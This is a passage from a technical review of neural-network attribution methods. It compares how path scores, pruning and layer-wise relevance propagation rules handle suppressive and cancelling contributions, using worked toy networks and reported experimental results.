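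Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, each of which responds to one kind of feature across the image. For 100 images, they switched off influential filters one at a time and measured the drop in the predicted class's logit. Conductance correlated with this drop at 0.79, internal influence at 0.49 and the filter's activation at 0.07. Activation times gradient did best, at 0.92, which they attribute to the design of the test, since switching off one filter is much like taking a single gradient step. The predicted class changed after they switched off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, whereas switching off the top ten by internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

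Neither experiment tests the scores of silenced units. At a = b = 1, switching off g has no effect because g is already off, but its conductance from (1, 0) is +2. The two numbers measure different things, so a high correlation with the effects of switching units off doesn't show whether a method can find this kind of suppression.

Path scores can be added in the same way for any other set of paths, such as those through a single connection or a group of units. If an analyst divides a set into smaller sets that don't overlap, their scores add up to the score of the original set. Liu and colleagues call this hierarchical completeness. It puts positive and negative contributions at different levels of detail on the same scale, so an analyst can measure how much cancellation each level hides.

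### Paths that cancel

Liu and colleagues use a separate toy network, with output d = a + b − ab, to show what unit scores can miss. Each input has a direct path to d and another through a hidden unit c, which supplies the product. With a zero baseline, the direct paths contribute a and b, and each path through c contributes −ab/2. At a = −1 and b = 2, a contributes −1 directly and +1 through c, for a total of zero.

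The output depends on a, even though a's score is 0. Setting a to 0 would lower d from 3 to 2, so with b present, a raises the output by 1. Without b, a would lower the output by 1. The zero is the average of these two effects, and the separate path scores at least show that it leaves something out.

One example from a trained network is the digit-classifier neuron that is highly active on images of a 3 but adds little to the logit for 3. It is in the first of three hidden layers with 128 units each, so 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths lead from it to each logit. Liu and colleagues found that its total for the 3 logit is small because strong positive and negative paths cancel, not because all the paths are weak. The positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for the 8 and 9 logits, where they leave a large remainder. The two totals also correspond to separate effects, since replacing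 the signals on all the positive paths, or on all the negative ones, with those from a black image changed the logit by roughly the amount their contributions predicted.

Liu and colleagues chose this neuron because its activation was a poor guide to its contribution, so it may be an extreme case. To see how common cancellation is, they examined every neuron in the layer for all 100 combinations of digit and logit. For each one, they divided the sum of the absolute contributions by the size of the net contribution. The ratio was about three times as large when they split a neuron's effect by path as when they split it by its 128 outgoing connections. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave nearly the same results.

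Some increase was to be expected, because dividing a total more finely can never reduce the sum of the absolute values. The factor of three is informative about these networks, but a cancellation ratio is meaningful only for the level of detail at which it was computed.

The claim that computation is sparser at the path level depends on measuring sparsity as a percentage. In a three-layer digit classifier, Liu and colleagues could account for half of the output change with less than 0.1% of the paths, compared with about 1% of the connections and nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. A list of paths is more detailed than a list of neurons, but it may be far longer.

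Cancellation was also widespread in a model that Liu and colleagues fitted to recordings from the mouse retina. The model predicts the firing of ganglion cells, which send visual signals from the eye to the brain. It has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, so summing the contributions over all positions within each channel gives 256 paths to each cell. Across the 36 recorded cells, the absolute contributions added up to a median of 6.2 times the net output, and negative paths supplied 45% of that sum.

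In the cell that Liu and colleagues describe in most detail, the strongest inhibitory paths passed through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. The inhibitory paths were also most active just when excitation peaked. Liu and colleagues suggest that inhibition sharpens bursts of firing instead of suppressing the cell continuously. Scores for single channels could not have shown where the excitatory and inhibitory paths met. However, this evidence is about the model, whose predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the cells' average responses to repeated showings of the same film.

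Competition between paths can also explain a network's mistakes. Lu and colleagues studied how an LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. An LSTM reads one word at a time and becomes a feedforward network once its steps are laid out in sequence. They explained the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, using a baseline halfway between the vectors for the subject's singular and plural forms.

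One path consistently carried the most positive attribution from the subject. Its share ranged from 47% in the simplest sentences, which had 16 paths, to 3% in sentences with more than 40,000 paths. In a phrase such as "the boys behind the tree", the second noun's signal followed the same type of path but favoured the wrong verb form. The subject's own path was no weaker than usual, so an error could occur because the opposing signal was too strong, even though the network had retained information about the subject.

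Lu and colleagues checked this by fixing the components on the second noun's path at their average values. Accuracy rose from 74% to 94% for singular subjects followed by plural nouns, and from 80% to 92% for plural subjects followed by singular nouns. This is direct evidence that a path with a negative score had been suppressing the right answer.

### Finding the strongest paths

Scoring 10²⁸ paths one by one is infeasible. For a single input without integration, the size of a path's contribution is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and finding the strongest path is like finding the longest route on a map with known distances. This shortcut doesn't work with integration, because a path's contribution becomes a sum of products, with one product for each step from the baseline to the input.

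Liu and colleagues instead use best-first branch and bound, which builds paths one unit at a time and postpones those that cannot yet be among the strongest. Suppose that a partial path has reached unit j. At integration step t, let v(t) be the product of its derivatives so far, including the change in the input and the length of the step. A single backward pass finds Rⱼ(t), the largest absolute product on any route from j to the output at that step. Every way of completing the path then satisfies

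|contribution| ≤ Σₜ |v(t)| Rⱼ(t).

The search always extends the partial path with the highest bound. When a complete path's exact score is at least as large as every remaining bound, no unexamined path can score higher, so the search returns that path and continues to the next.

In the small network with (1, 0) as the baseline, the line divides into two halves, with g on in the first and off in the second. Input a doesn't change, so its bound is 0. For b, v is ½ in each half. The strongest onward route has size 4 in the first half, through g, and size 1 in the second, through h, so the bound is ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. Extending the path from b by one hidden unit gives bounds of 2 through g and 1 through h. The path through g has a score of exactly 2, so the search returns it without completing the path through h.

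The first bound was too high because it combined the best route in each half, although no single path was best in both. If bounds are much too high, the search wastes time on weak paths, and it is not guaranteed to finish quickly. In practice, it found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop. Memory use peaked at 80 GB, more than twice what the laptop had. Larger models are harder to handle. For the 2019 language model GPT-2 small, the derivatives between individual neurons in one pair of layers would take up 2.5 terabytes.

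Searching for paths only among the most important neurons or connections in each layer would take less computation. To recover all the strongest paths this way, Liu and colleagues had to list about 100 times as many paths as they wanted when they selected connections, and about 10,000 times as many when they selected neurons. Cancellation is a plausible reason, since a strong path can run through a neuron with a small net effect.

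The search ranks paths by absolute size, so suppressive paths can rank as high as excitatory ones. But the strongest paths may not add up to anywhere near the output change, because the omitted paths can have a large total. The list will also miss any path whose gates are never all open at once between the baseline and the input, such as b → g → y when the baseline is (0, 0).

### When a new baseline reverses a path

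Liu and colleagues tested how the baseline affects the digit classifier's neuron, using 1,012 images of a 3. They compared a black baseline with grey, white and the average digit image. For each comparison, they left out the images on which all the path scores were zero, nearly half of the total. On the great majority of the rest, almost none of the 1,000 strongest paths changed sign. On a few images, almost all of these paths did, but only with the grey and average baselines.

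The reversals occurred when the neuron's activation on the image was between its activations at the two baselines, so its activation rose from one baseline to the image and fell from the other.

This all-or-nothing pattern follows from the arithmetic of ReLU networks. The neuron is in the first hidden layer, so its pre-activation changes at a constant rate along a straight line, and its value can only rise or only fall. The sign of the score for each path leading from it depends on that direction and on the fixed weights. A new baseline must therefore reverse all the non-zero path scores on an image or none of them. Similarly, a path that starts at an input can change sign only if the new baseline reverses the direction of that input's change.

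Stable signs are thus weaker evidence of a robust explanation than they may seem. A new baseline can change which paths are open and for how long, altering the result without reversing any path's sign. This is how b's total changes sign between (0, 0) and (1, 0) in the small network. The digit classifier's ranking was fairly stable, with the strongest paths generally overlapping by more than 80%. However, all four baselines were images without a particular digit, and comparing a 3 with an 8, for example, could change the ranking more.

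Signs are less constrained in other architectures. Liu and colleagues also examined a vision transformer, an image classifier whose attention heads move information between parts of the image. Some patterns of contribution across pairs of heads reversed sign between images of the same class, even with a single baseline.

### Methods that keep only some units

Selecting a small set of units and explaining the output through those alone also shortens an explanation. The selection rule determines whether the explanation still includes suppressive effects.

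Lim and colleagues work backwards from the output, keeping the units in each layer that most raise the target class relative to the others. This lets them explain parts of an image separately, such as the eyes and ears of a fox. In their two-input network from earlier, the algorithm drops the first-layer unit that lowers the output. The remaining units and biases give an output of 4, while the full network outputs 3.

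Lim and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the full linear model for that input mixes reasons for and against the predicted class. That is reasonable for someone who wants to see only the supporting evidence. But the unit that the algorithm removed causes the entire difference between 4 and 3, so the result can't explain the output.

Pruning methods look for the smallest set of units that gives the same output when all the others are set to zero. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues show that such a set may have little to do with how the original network produced its output. Removing an active unit changes the inputs to later units and can turn on some that were off. To demonstrate the problem, they designed a pruning algorithm that removes only active units. They ran it on the VGG-16 image classifier until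 10% of the units remained, and about 69% of these had been off in the original network. With distillation-guided routing, an existing method that learns a strength for each unit, the figure was about 8% when all the strengths started at 1.

Khakzar and colleagues treat units that turn on when other units are pruned as artefacts. This is right if the aim is to find the units that carried the original signal. But these units are useful evidence for studying suppression, because the pruned units had been keeping them off.

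They instead select units by their contributions, using zero as the baseline for each unit's own value. They prove that a unit that is off always contributes zero under this rule, so it never enters the selected pathway. This result depends on the baseline. At a = b = 1, g contributes zero under their rule but has a conductance of +2 when the baseline is the input (1, 0), where g is on.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of units that act together. Its method, CODEC, computes how much each channel in a layer contributes to the top logit for each of 50,000 images. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each image's contributions from a small number of recurring patterns, called modes. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely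 related to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

A channel's contributions can be positive or negative. In early layers of the ResNet-50 classifier, channels with large positive contributions tended to also have large negative ones at other positions in the image. This association weakened in later layers, where channels were more likely to act in one direction. Melander and colleagues built the modes from positive contributions only, so a mode identifies channels that jointly support a class but omits any that suppress it. Each channel's score is also a sum over all the paths through it, so information about cancellation between those paths is lost before the scores reach the autoencoder.

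Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a vision transformer and compared its modes with modes built from activations. In the deeper half of the network, removing the features most prominent in a class's activation mode harmed performance on other classes more than on the class itself. They suggest that strongly active features in these layers may both represent a class and suppress the response to it, as some inhibitory neurons do for a visual feature.

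## Passing relevance back layer by layer

Scoring paths one at a time keeps the most detail, but it takes a lot of computation in large networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, gives every input and hidden unit a total score without listing any paths. It treats the output's value as an amount of relevance and divides it among the units in the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the inputs.

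Let Rⱼ be the relevance of unit j, and Rᵢ←ⱼ the part of it that j passes to unit i in the layer below. Then

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ and Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.

The equation on the left is the conservation rule, under which a unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to the law that the electric current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. If the rule holds at every unit, the relevance of the inputs adds up to the output.

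Because paths merge at each unit, the calculation uses each connection only once. The 12-layer network in which Liu and colleagues counted about 10²⁸ paths has about 280,000 connections. Merging discards the individual path scores, but an analyst can recover some detail by keeping only the relevance that passes through a chosen unit.

### The rules

LRP is a family of methods, which differ in how a unit divides its relevance. Let qⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢxᵢ be the contribution of unit i, with value xᵢ, to the pre-activation zⱼ of unit j. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

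Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qⱼᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

In the small network at a = b = 1, the output is 2 and g is off, so h gets all the relevance. Input a contributes 3 to h and b contributes −1, for a total of 2. The basic rule therefore assigns relevance 3/2 × 2 = 3 to a and −1/2 × 2 = −1 to b.

This rule is unstable when zⱼ is close to zero. If a unit receives +10 and −9.9, its pre-activation is 0.1, and the two shares are 100 and −99 times its relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator:

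Rᵢ = Σⱼ [qⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ.

*EVO-LRP* (2025) describes the constant ε as a way to handle small or conflicting contributions. It also makes some relevance disappear, though the loss is usually negligible with ε = 0.001, the value in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). ε shrinks all of a unit's shares by the same factor, so a larger ε filters out units rather than connections, although *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes it as ensuring that only the stronger connections receive relevance. Units with small pre-activations lose the most, including those whose excitation and suppression nearly cancel. In the example of +10 and −9.9, setting ε to 0.1 removes half of the relevance.

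The gamma rule favours positive weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢ(wⱼᵢ + γwⱼᵢ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺)] Rⱼ,

where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0, this is the basic rule. As γ grows, the shares of the negative weights shrink towards zero.

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive contributions, q⁺, and the negative ones, q⁻:

Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ back to the units i that feed it, which gives unit i the relevance Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α qⱼᵢ⁺ / Σₖ qⱼₖ⁺ − β qⱼᵢ⁻ / Σₖ qⱼₖ⁻] Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Here qⱼᵢ is the contribution of unit i to the input of unit j, and qⱼᵢ⁺ and qⱼᵢ⁻ are its positive and negative parts. The constant β sets the weight given to negative, or suppressive, contributions.

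Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives the positive contributions twice the unit's relevance and the negative ones minus the unit's relevance. Starting from a relevance of 2 at h, the rules give these results:

| Rule at h | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | +2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 2 | +2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
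| α = 1, β = 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | +4 | −2 | 2 |

Input b lowers h by 1, and only the basic rule gives b a score that matches. Under α = 2, β = 1, the size of b's score is a poor measure of how strongly b suppresses h. If b contributed −0.01 instead of −1, h would be 2.99 and b's score would be −2.99, because b would still be the only negative contribution and would receive the whole negative share.

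Montavon and colleagues recommend α = 1, β = 0 as the default for hidden layers, and α = 2, β = 1 if the analyst needs negative relevance or the heatmap is too diffuse. They report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. For text classification, they mention successful uses of the epsilon rule.

Analysts often use different rules in different layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applies the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and a special rule for pixels near the input. Sarpong and Commey instead use the gamma rule in the upper layers, but they too say that such combinations match a model's behaviour better than any single rule. Montavon and colleagues suggest testing each rule by removing the parts of the input it scores highest, then choosing the rule that makes the output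 fall fastest. This test mainly rewards rules that find support for the output, so it is a weak guide to how well they handle suppression.

### When the total doubles

The table applies each rule only at h. At the output, h contributes 2 to y and g contributes 0. If we also use α = 2, β = 1 there, the negative term becomes 0/0 because there are no negative contributions, and software drops it. The positive share is still doubled, so h gets 4. Input a then gets 8 and b gets −4, for a total of 4, twice the actual output.

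Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that the alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only if every unit receives both positive and negative contributions, a condition that the literature leaves implicit. Each unit with only positive contributions multiplies the relevance passing through it by α, so the error can compound over several layers. They correct this by dividing relevance in the ordinary proportions wherever one kind of contribution is missing. With this correction, h gets 2 in the small network, and the inputs get 4 and −2 as in the table.

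### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives each unit its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that value. This is true at the output, where the relevance is y and the gradient is 1. Suppose it is also true of some layer, so that Rⱼ = xⱼ ∂y/∂xⱼ. An active ReLU unit has xⱼ = zⱼ, which cancels the denominator in the basic rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) zⱼ Gⱼ ∂y/∂xⱼ = xᵢ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ Gⱼ ∂y/∂xⱼ = xᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ.

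The gate Gⱼ removes inactive units, which have no relevance to pass on. The last step uses the chain rule. The result therefore holds for the layer below, and so for every layer down to the inputs.

In *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019), Nam, Gur and colleagues credit Ancona and colleagues with proving the equality for the epsilon rule in 2018. The equality is exact only as ε approaches zero. Gibaru and Nyiri prove it for networks that also contain max-pooling units.

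The basic rule is the plain path sum, which adds the contributions of all paths from each input. It therefore misses silenced units, and its scores can jump when a gate changes even though the output does not jump.

In a network with biases, the equality holds only if zⱼ includes the bias, which then absorbs a share of the relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the biases in VGG-16 absorbed 92% of the output on average under the basic rule. Half of the relevance in the pixel maps was negative, and the signs alternated from pixel to pixel.

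The equality also depends on the activation function. ConvNeXt-Tiny, another image classifier, uses GELU, a smooth function whose output is not just its input times 0 or 1. For this network, the maps from the basic rule and from gradient times input had a rank correlation of only 0.12.

### What deep Taylor decomposition justifies

Taylor decomposition provides a mathematical argument for α = 1, β = 0. It starts from a nearby input, called a root point, where the function is zero. Each input's score is its difference from the root point times the gradient there. Doing this for a whole deep network is intractable, so *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) solves a separate, simpler problem for each unit.

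Montavon and colleagues give the derivation for a ReLU unit whose relevance is its value times a positive constant. To find the root point, they move all the inputs with positive weights towards zero together, leaving the others unchanged, until the unit's relevance reaches zero. Inputs with negative weights have not moved, so they receive no relevance, and the rest share it in proportion to their positive contributions. This is the rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

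For h at a = b = 1, b stays at 1 while a falls to ⅓, where 3a − 1 = 0. Since a changes by ⅔ and has a weight of 3, a gets 2 and b gets 0. Integrated gradients gave the same scores with (0, 1) as the baseline, which also keeps b fixed. Neither result shows that b suppresses h.

The derivation requires biases to be zero or negative, since a positive bias could keep a unit on even after all its positively weighted inputs reached zero. To repeat the derivation in the next layer down, the relevance of each unit there must again be its value times a nearly constant factor. For unit i, this factor is

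cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ⁺ (xⱼ / Σₖ qⱼₖ⁺) cⱼ.

Montavon and colleagues argue that cᵢ depends only weakly on xᵢ because the two nested sums dilute its effect. This is plausible in a wide layer. But without biases, the fraction in brackets is the share of unit j's excitation left after inhibition, so they are in effect assuming that the strength of inhibition is roughly fixed. If a were a hidden unit, the term for h in its factor would be 3 when b = 0 but 2 when b = 1.

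Different root points lead to different rules. For pixels with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the deep Taylor rule at the first layer is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwⱼᵢ − lᵢwⱼᵢ⁺ − uᵢwⱼᵢ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwⱼₖ − lₖwⱼₖ⁺ − uₖwⱼₖ⁻)] Rⱼ,

where w⁻ is w if w is negative and 0 otherwise. This is the pixel rule that *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applies near the input. Unlike the rules above, it can give credit for an absence. Suppose a and b both range from 0 to 1, and take a = 1, b = 0. At h, the numerator is 3 for a and 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1 for b. Input b therefore gets a quarter of h's relevance for being absent, because the rule compares it with the value at which it would suppress h most.

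Deep Taylor scores can also change more smoothly than gradient-times-input scores. Montavon and colleagues built the function max(x₁, x₂) from ReLU units. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, gradient times input gives all the credit to x₁, while the deep Taylor rule gives 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. As the inputs become equal, the deep Taylor scores converge smoothly, but gradient times input switches all the credit from one input to the other.

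However, the smoothness depends on how the network computes the maximum. Gibaru and Nyiri show that if a single max-pooling unit computes it and passes all relevance to the larger input, the explanation jumps under every rule they consider when the other input becomes larger. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different explanations, which violates implementation invariance. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing a pooling unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their values, which avoids the jump.

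Sarpong and Commey add that some LRP rules violate the dummy axiom. For example, take y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂). For positive inputs, y equals x₁, so x₂ has no effect. But at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores the second unit and assigns each input a relevance of ½. The basic rule assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

Deep Taylor decomposition doesn't justify rules with β above zero. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the original work left the mathematical modelling of the general alpha-beta rule as an open problem. Until recently, the main argument for α = 2, β = 1 was therefore that it worked well in experiments.

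### Each rule as a way of routing weight over paths

At each step back through the network, a rule multiplies relevance by a share. A weight path's score is therefore the output times the product of the shares along it, and LRP sums these scores without listing them. In the earlier disinhibition example (a = 3, b = 1), both hidden units are on and y = 6, so we can compare all four paths.

| Weight path | Basic | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
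|---|---|---|---|
| a → h → y | +9 | +6 | +24 |
| b → h → y | −1 | 0 | −12 |
| a → g → y | −6 | 0 | −12 |
| b → g → y | +4 | 0 | +6 |
| Total for a | +3 | +6 | +12 |
| Total for b | +3 | 0 | −6 |

Under α = 2, β = 1, each path has the correct sign, including the disinhibitory path from b through g. But b's total is −6, which has the wrong sign, because raising b a little would raise the output. The basic rule gives b +3. The total is wrong because the sizes of the path scores depend on α, β and the shares within each unit, not on how much each path adds to the output.

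The absolute path scores in the last column add up to 54, or nine times the output. With α = 2 and β = 1, each layer can triple this sum, because a relevance of 1 becomes +2 and −1. Gibaru and Nyiri found that in ConvNeXt-Tiny, the absolute relevance of the inputs had a median of 21 times the output, even after some of the relevance had cancelled.

Nam and colleagues ran the positive and negative parts of the rule separately on images and found that the same regions of an object received large amounts of both positive and negative relevance. In the combined map, most of this relevance cancelled, leaving positive and negative spots close together.

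### Positive and negative weights as opposing players

*Playing the Network Backward* describes the routing as a game between two players, here called Plus and Minus. It builds on Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), who proved that a ReLU network's output is the value of a game played backwards through its units.

In the version of the game that yields gradients, play starts at the output, and Plus moves first. At each unit, the current player can stop, for a reward of zero, or continue to the layer below. If they continue, chance picks a connection with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. A positive weight keeps the turn with the same player, while a negative weight passes it to the opponent. When play reaches an input, the current player receives its value if positive, and the opponent receives its absolute value if negative. Biases along the way are awarded by the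 same rule.

The best strategy is to continue if the unit's pre-activation is positive and stop if it is negative, so the players' decisions match the gates. The turns match the sign rule because it is Plus's turn at the end of a path with an even number of negative weights and Minus's turn if the number is odd.

At a = 3 and b = 1, play moves from y to h with probability ⅓, leaving Plus to move, or to g with probability ⅔, handing the turn to Minus. From h, it reaches b with probability ¼ and the turn passes to Minus. From g, it reaches b with probability ⅔ and the turn returns to Plus. To turn these probabilities back into weights, we multiply by the sum of absolute weights at each unit on the path, which is 3 at y, 4 at h and 3 at g. The paths to b then have a weight of

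- 3 × 3 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 4 with Plus to move
- 3 × 4 × ⅓ × ¼ = 1 with Minus to move.

The difference, 3, is the gradient of y with respect to b. The paper proves that this works in general and that the players' best strategies form an equilibrium, so neither could gain by changing their decisions. Keeping the two totals separate also shows that b has both a disinhibitory and a suppressive effect.

A second version of the game produces the alpha-beta rule. Chance determines only whether the weight is positive or negative, and the player to move then chooses the connection. The game rewards players for spreading their choices as well as for reaching high values. At the standard setting of this reward, the best strategy is to choose connections in proportion to their contributions, which gives the shares in the alpha-beta formula. The parameters α and β set how much the positive and negative branches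 count, and ε corresponds to an option to leave the game.

This gives the general alpha-beta rule the mathematical model that deep Taylor decomposition lacked. But it doesn't show that α = 2, β = 1 is a good choice, since other values correspond to equilibria too. The paper says a network's architecture does not determine a single game.

The game is useful in practice because changing it leads to new rules. Reducing the reward for spreading choices concentrates relevance on the strongest connections, and making players risk-averse reduces the relevance passing through noise-sensitive units. The paper reports tests of such changes on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with the attention patterns held fixed. Settings for each method were chosen on 50 images and tested on 565 others.

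| Method on ViT-B/16 | Localisation (higher is better) | Score after removing top pixels (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alpha-beta rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Adapted alpha-beta rule | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| Gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP, a rule for transformers | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

Localisation measures how much of the attribution falls on the object. The adapted rule was clearly best at this, and it also led on a second dataset without new tuning, scoring 0.459 compared with 0.413 for the next-best method. However, it did worse than the standard rule on the other two measures. If a classifier also uses the background, a map that puts more relevance on the object can be a less accurate explanation of the prediction.

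### Relevance as transport

Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules from an optimisation problem instead. They treat relevance as a flow from the output back to the inputs. The flow must start with the output's value, and the amount entering each hidden unit must equal the amount leaving it. Reference proportions for dividing each unit's relevance are calculated from the forward pass. Among the flows that satisfy the constraints, the method selects the one whose proportions are closest to the reference in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

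The solution is unique, and each choice of reference gives a rule:

- Using the signed contributions gives the basic rule.
- Using only the positive contributions gives α = 1, β = 0.
- Weighting the positive and negative contributions separately gives the general alpha-beta rule, provided that every unit has both.

The minimum difference is always zero, because a flow can follow the reference's proportions exactly at every unit. The theorem therefore does little to help choose between rules, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that it neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful explanation. It is useful because it makes conservation an explicit constraint, which is how they identified the doubling problem and its correction.

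The optimisation also leads to a new method, Sinkhorn relevance propagation. The standard rules work from the top down, so they divide a unit's relevance without considering the layers below. The Sinkhorn method compares the whole flow with the reference, one connection at a time. For example, suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The standard rule sends 4 through the first hidden unit, while the Sinkhorn method sends 10/3 because it also considers the input's equal contributions to the two units.

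This can make the result depend on arbitrary scaling. If we multiply the first hidden unit's value by 9 and divide its output weight by 9, the network computes the same function, but the Sinkhorn flow through that unit rises to 30/7. Under the standard rule, the flow through it stays at 4.

Gibaru and Nyiri compared the methods on VGG-16. To measure faithfulness, they blurred patches of 200 photographs in order of relevance, from highest to lowest and then from lowest to highest, and compared the effects on the output. A method scores well if blurring the most relevant patches first does much more damage than blurring the least relevant first. They also measured how much absolute relevance fell on the animal in 200 pet photographs. On 50 more photographs, they compared the absolute maps for the two highest-scoring classes.

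| Rule on VGG-16 | Output left to biases | Negative share of pixel relevance | Faithfulness | Relevance on the animal | Correlation between the two classes' maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| α = 2, β = 1, corrected | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |

A random map scored −0.001 for faithfulness, so the basic rule was only slightly better than chance. The two alpha-beta rules did equally well, and including negative relevance improved localisation. The alpha-beta rules were also more stable. When Gibaru and Nyiri added tiny random noise to the pixels, the basic rule's map changed by 1.5%, compared with less than 0.1% for the alpha-beta rules.

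The results in the last column are a serious problem for anyone asking why the network chose one class over another. Under every rule except the basic one, the maps for the top two classes ranked the pixels almost identically. Gibaru and Nyiri explain that the choice of class affects these rules only at the output layer, after which relevance spreads in the same proportions for every class. The maps may show where the network found evidence, but they are little help in identifying which evidence favoured the chosen class.

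Gibaru and Nyiri also varied α between units, so that strongly active units send more relevance to their positive contributions and weakly active units send more to their negative ones. This rule had the highest faithfulness on ConvNeXt-Tiny, at 0.249, compared with 0.216 for a corrected version of α = 1, β = 0. But on VGG-16 it gives positive relevance to both excitatory and inhibitory contributions, so its maps can't distinguish support from suppression.

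When all the shares are positive, the flow also shows which hidden units carry the relevance of a particular part of the image. In the pet photographs, with α = 1 and β = 0, half of the relevance that ended on the animal's head passed through a median of 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Relevance for the head and body mostly passed through different channels. With α = 2 and β = 1, the totals still add up, but they no longer measure amounts of evidence, because a channel's positive and negative paths to the same region can cancel.

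## Keeping negative contributions visible

Suppression is easiest to trace when the suppressed unit stays active, because the negative contribution still passes through it to the output. Even so, many attribution methods discard that contribution or report it in a form that hides its effect.

### Two units with the same value

Suppose two ReLU units, P and Q, each have a value of 1 and feed the output with a weight of 1. P receives a single contribution of +1, while Q receives +10 from one input and −9 from another.

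| Method | Input to P | Excitatory input to Q | Suppressive input to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed (basic) rule | +1 | +10 | −9 |
| Positive-only rule | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Absolute value of the signed scores | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The positive-only rule, which is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, gives P and Q the same explanation. But without its suppressive input, Q would be 10. If the excitatory input to each fell by a tenth, Q would fall to 0, while P would fall only to 0.9.

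The signed rule shows the conflict at Q, but the resulting heatmap can mislead. P and Q add the same amount to the output, yet a heatmap scaled to its largest score would make P's input look ten times weaker than Q's strongest input. If both contributions to Q come from the same pixel through different features, the pixel's total is +1 and the map no longer shows the conflict. Taking absolute values before adding gives that pixel a score of 19, which shows the size of its contributions but not whether they raise or lower the output.

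*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) compares signed and absolute pixel rankings on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With pixels ranked by signed score, accuracy dipped when between about 20% and 80% of the top pixels were used, which suggests, according to the paper, that pixels with negative scores matter too. With pixels ranked by absolute score, the top 5% were enough for over 98% accuracy on every digit, although the signed ranking did better at very small percentages. Many of the negative pixels lay close to the digit's strokes. The absolute ranking therefore helps find pixels that the network relies on, but it doesn't show which of them count against the digit.

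### Why positive-only maps look alike for every class

Discarding negative contributions causes a second problem, which worsens with depth. At each layer, the positive-only rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix of nonnegative shares. The map for a class is the product of these matrices applied to that class's score.

In a network where every layer uses the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the first class's relevance splits 2:1 between the first and second units, and the second class's relevance splits 1:2.

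| Layers | Scores for the first class | Scores for the second class | Ratio of larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 14, 13 | 13, 14 | about 1.08 |

After ten layers the ratio is about 1.00003. Dividing by 3 at every layer would conserve relevance without changing any ratio. The product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. At rank one, the choice of class can change only the overall scale of the map, and heatmaps are usually rescaled, which removes that difference.

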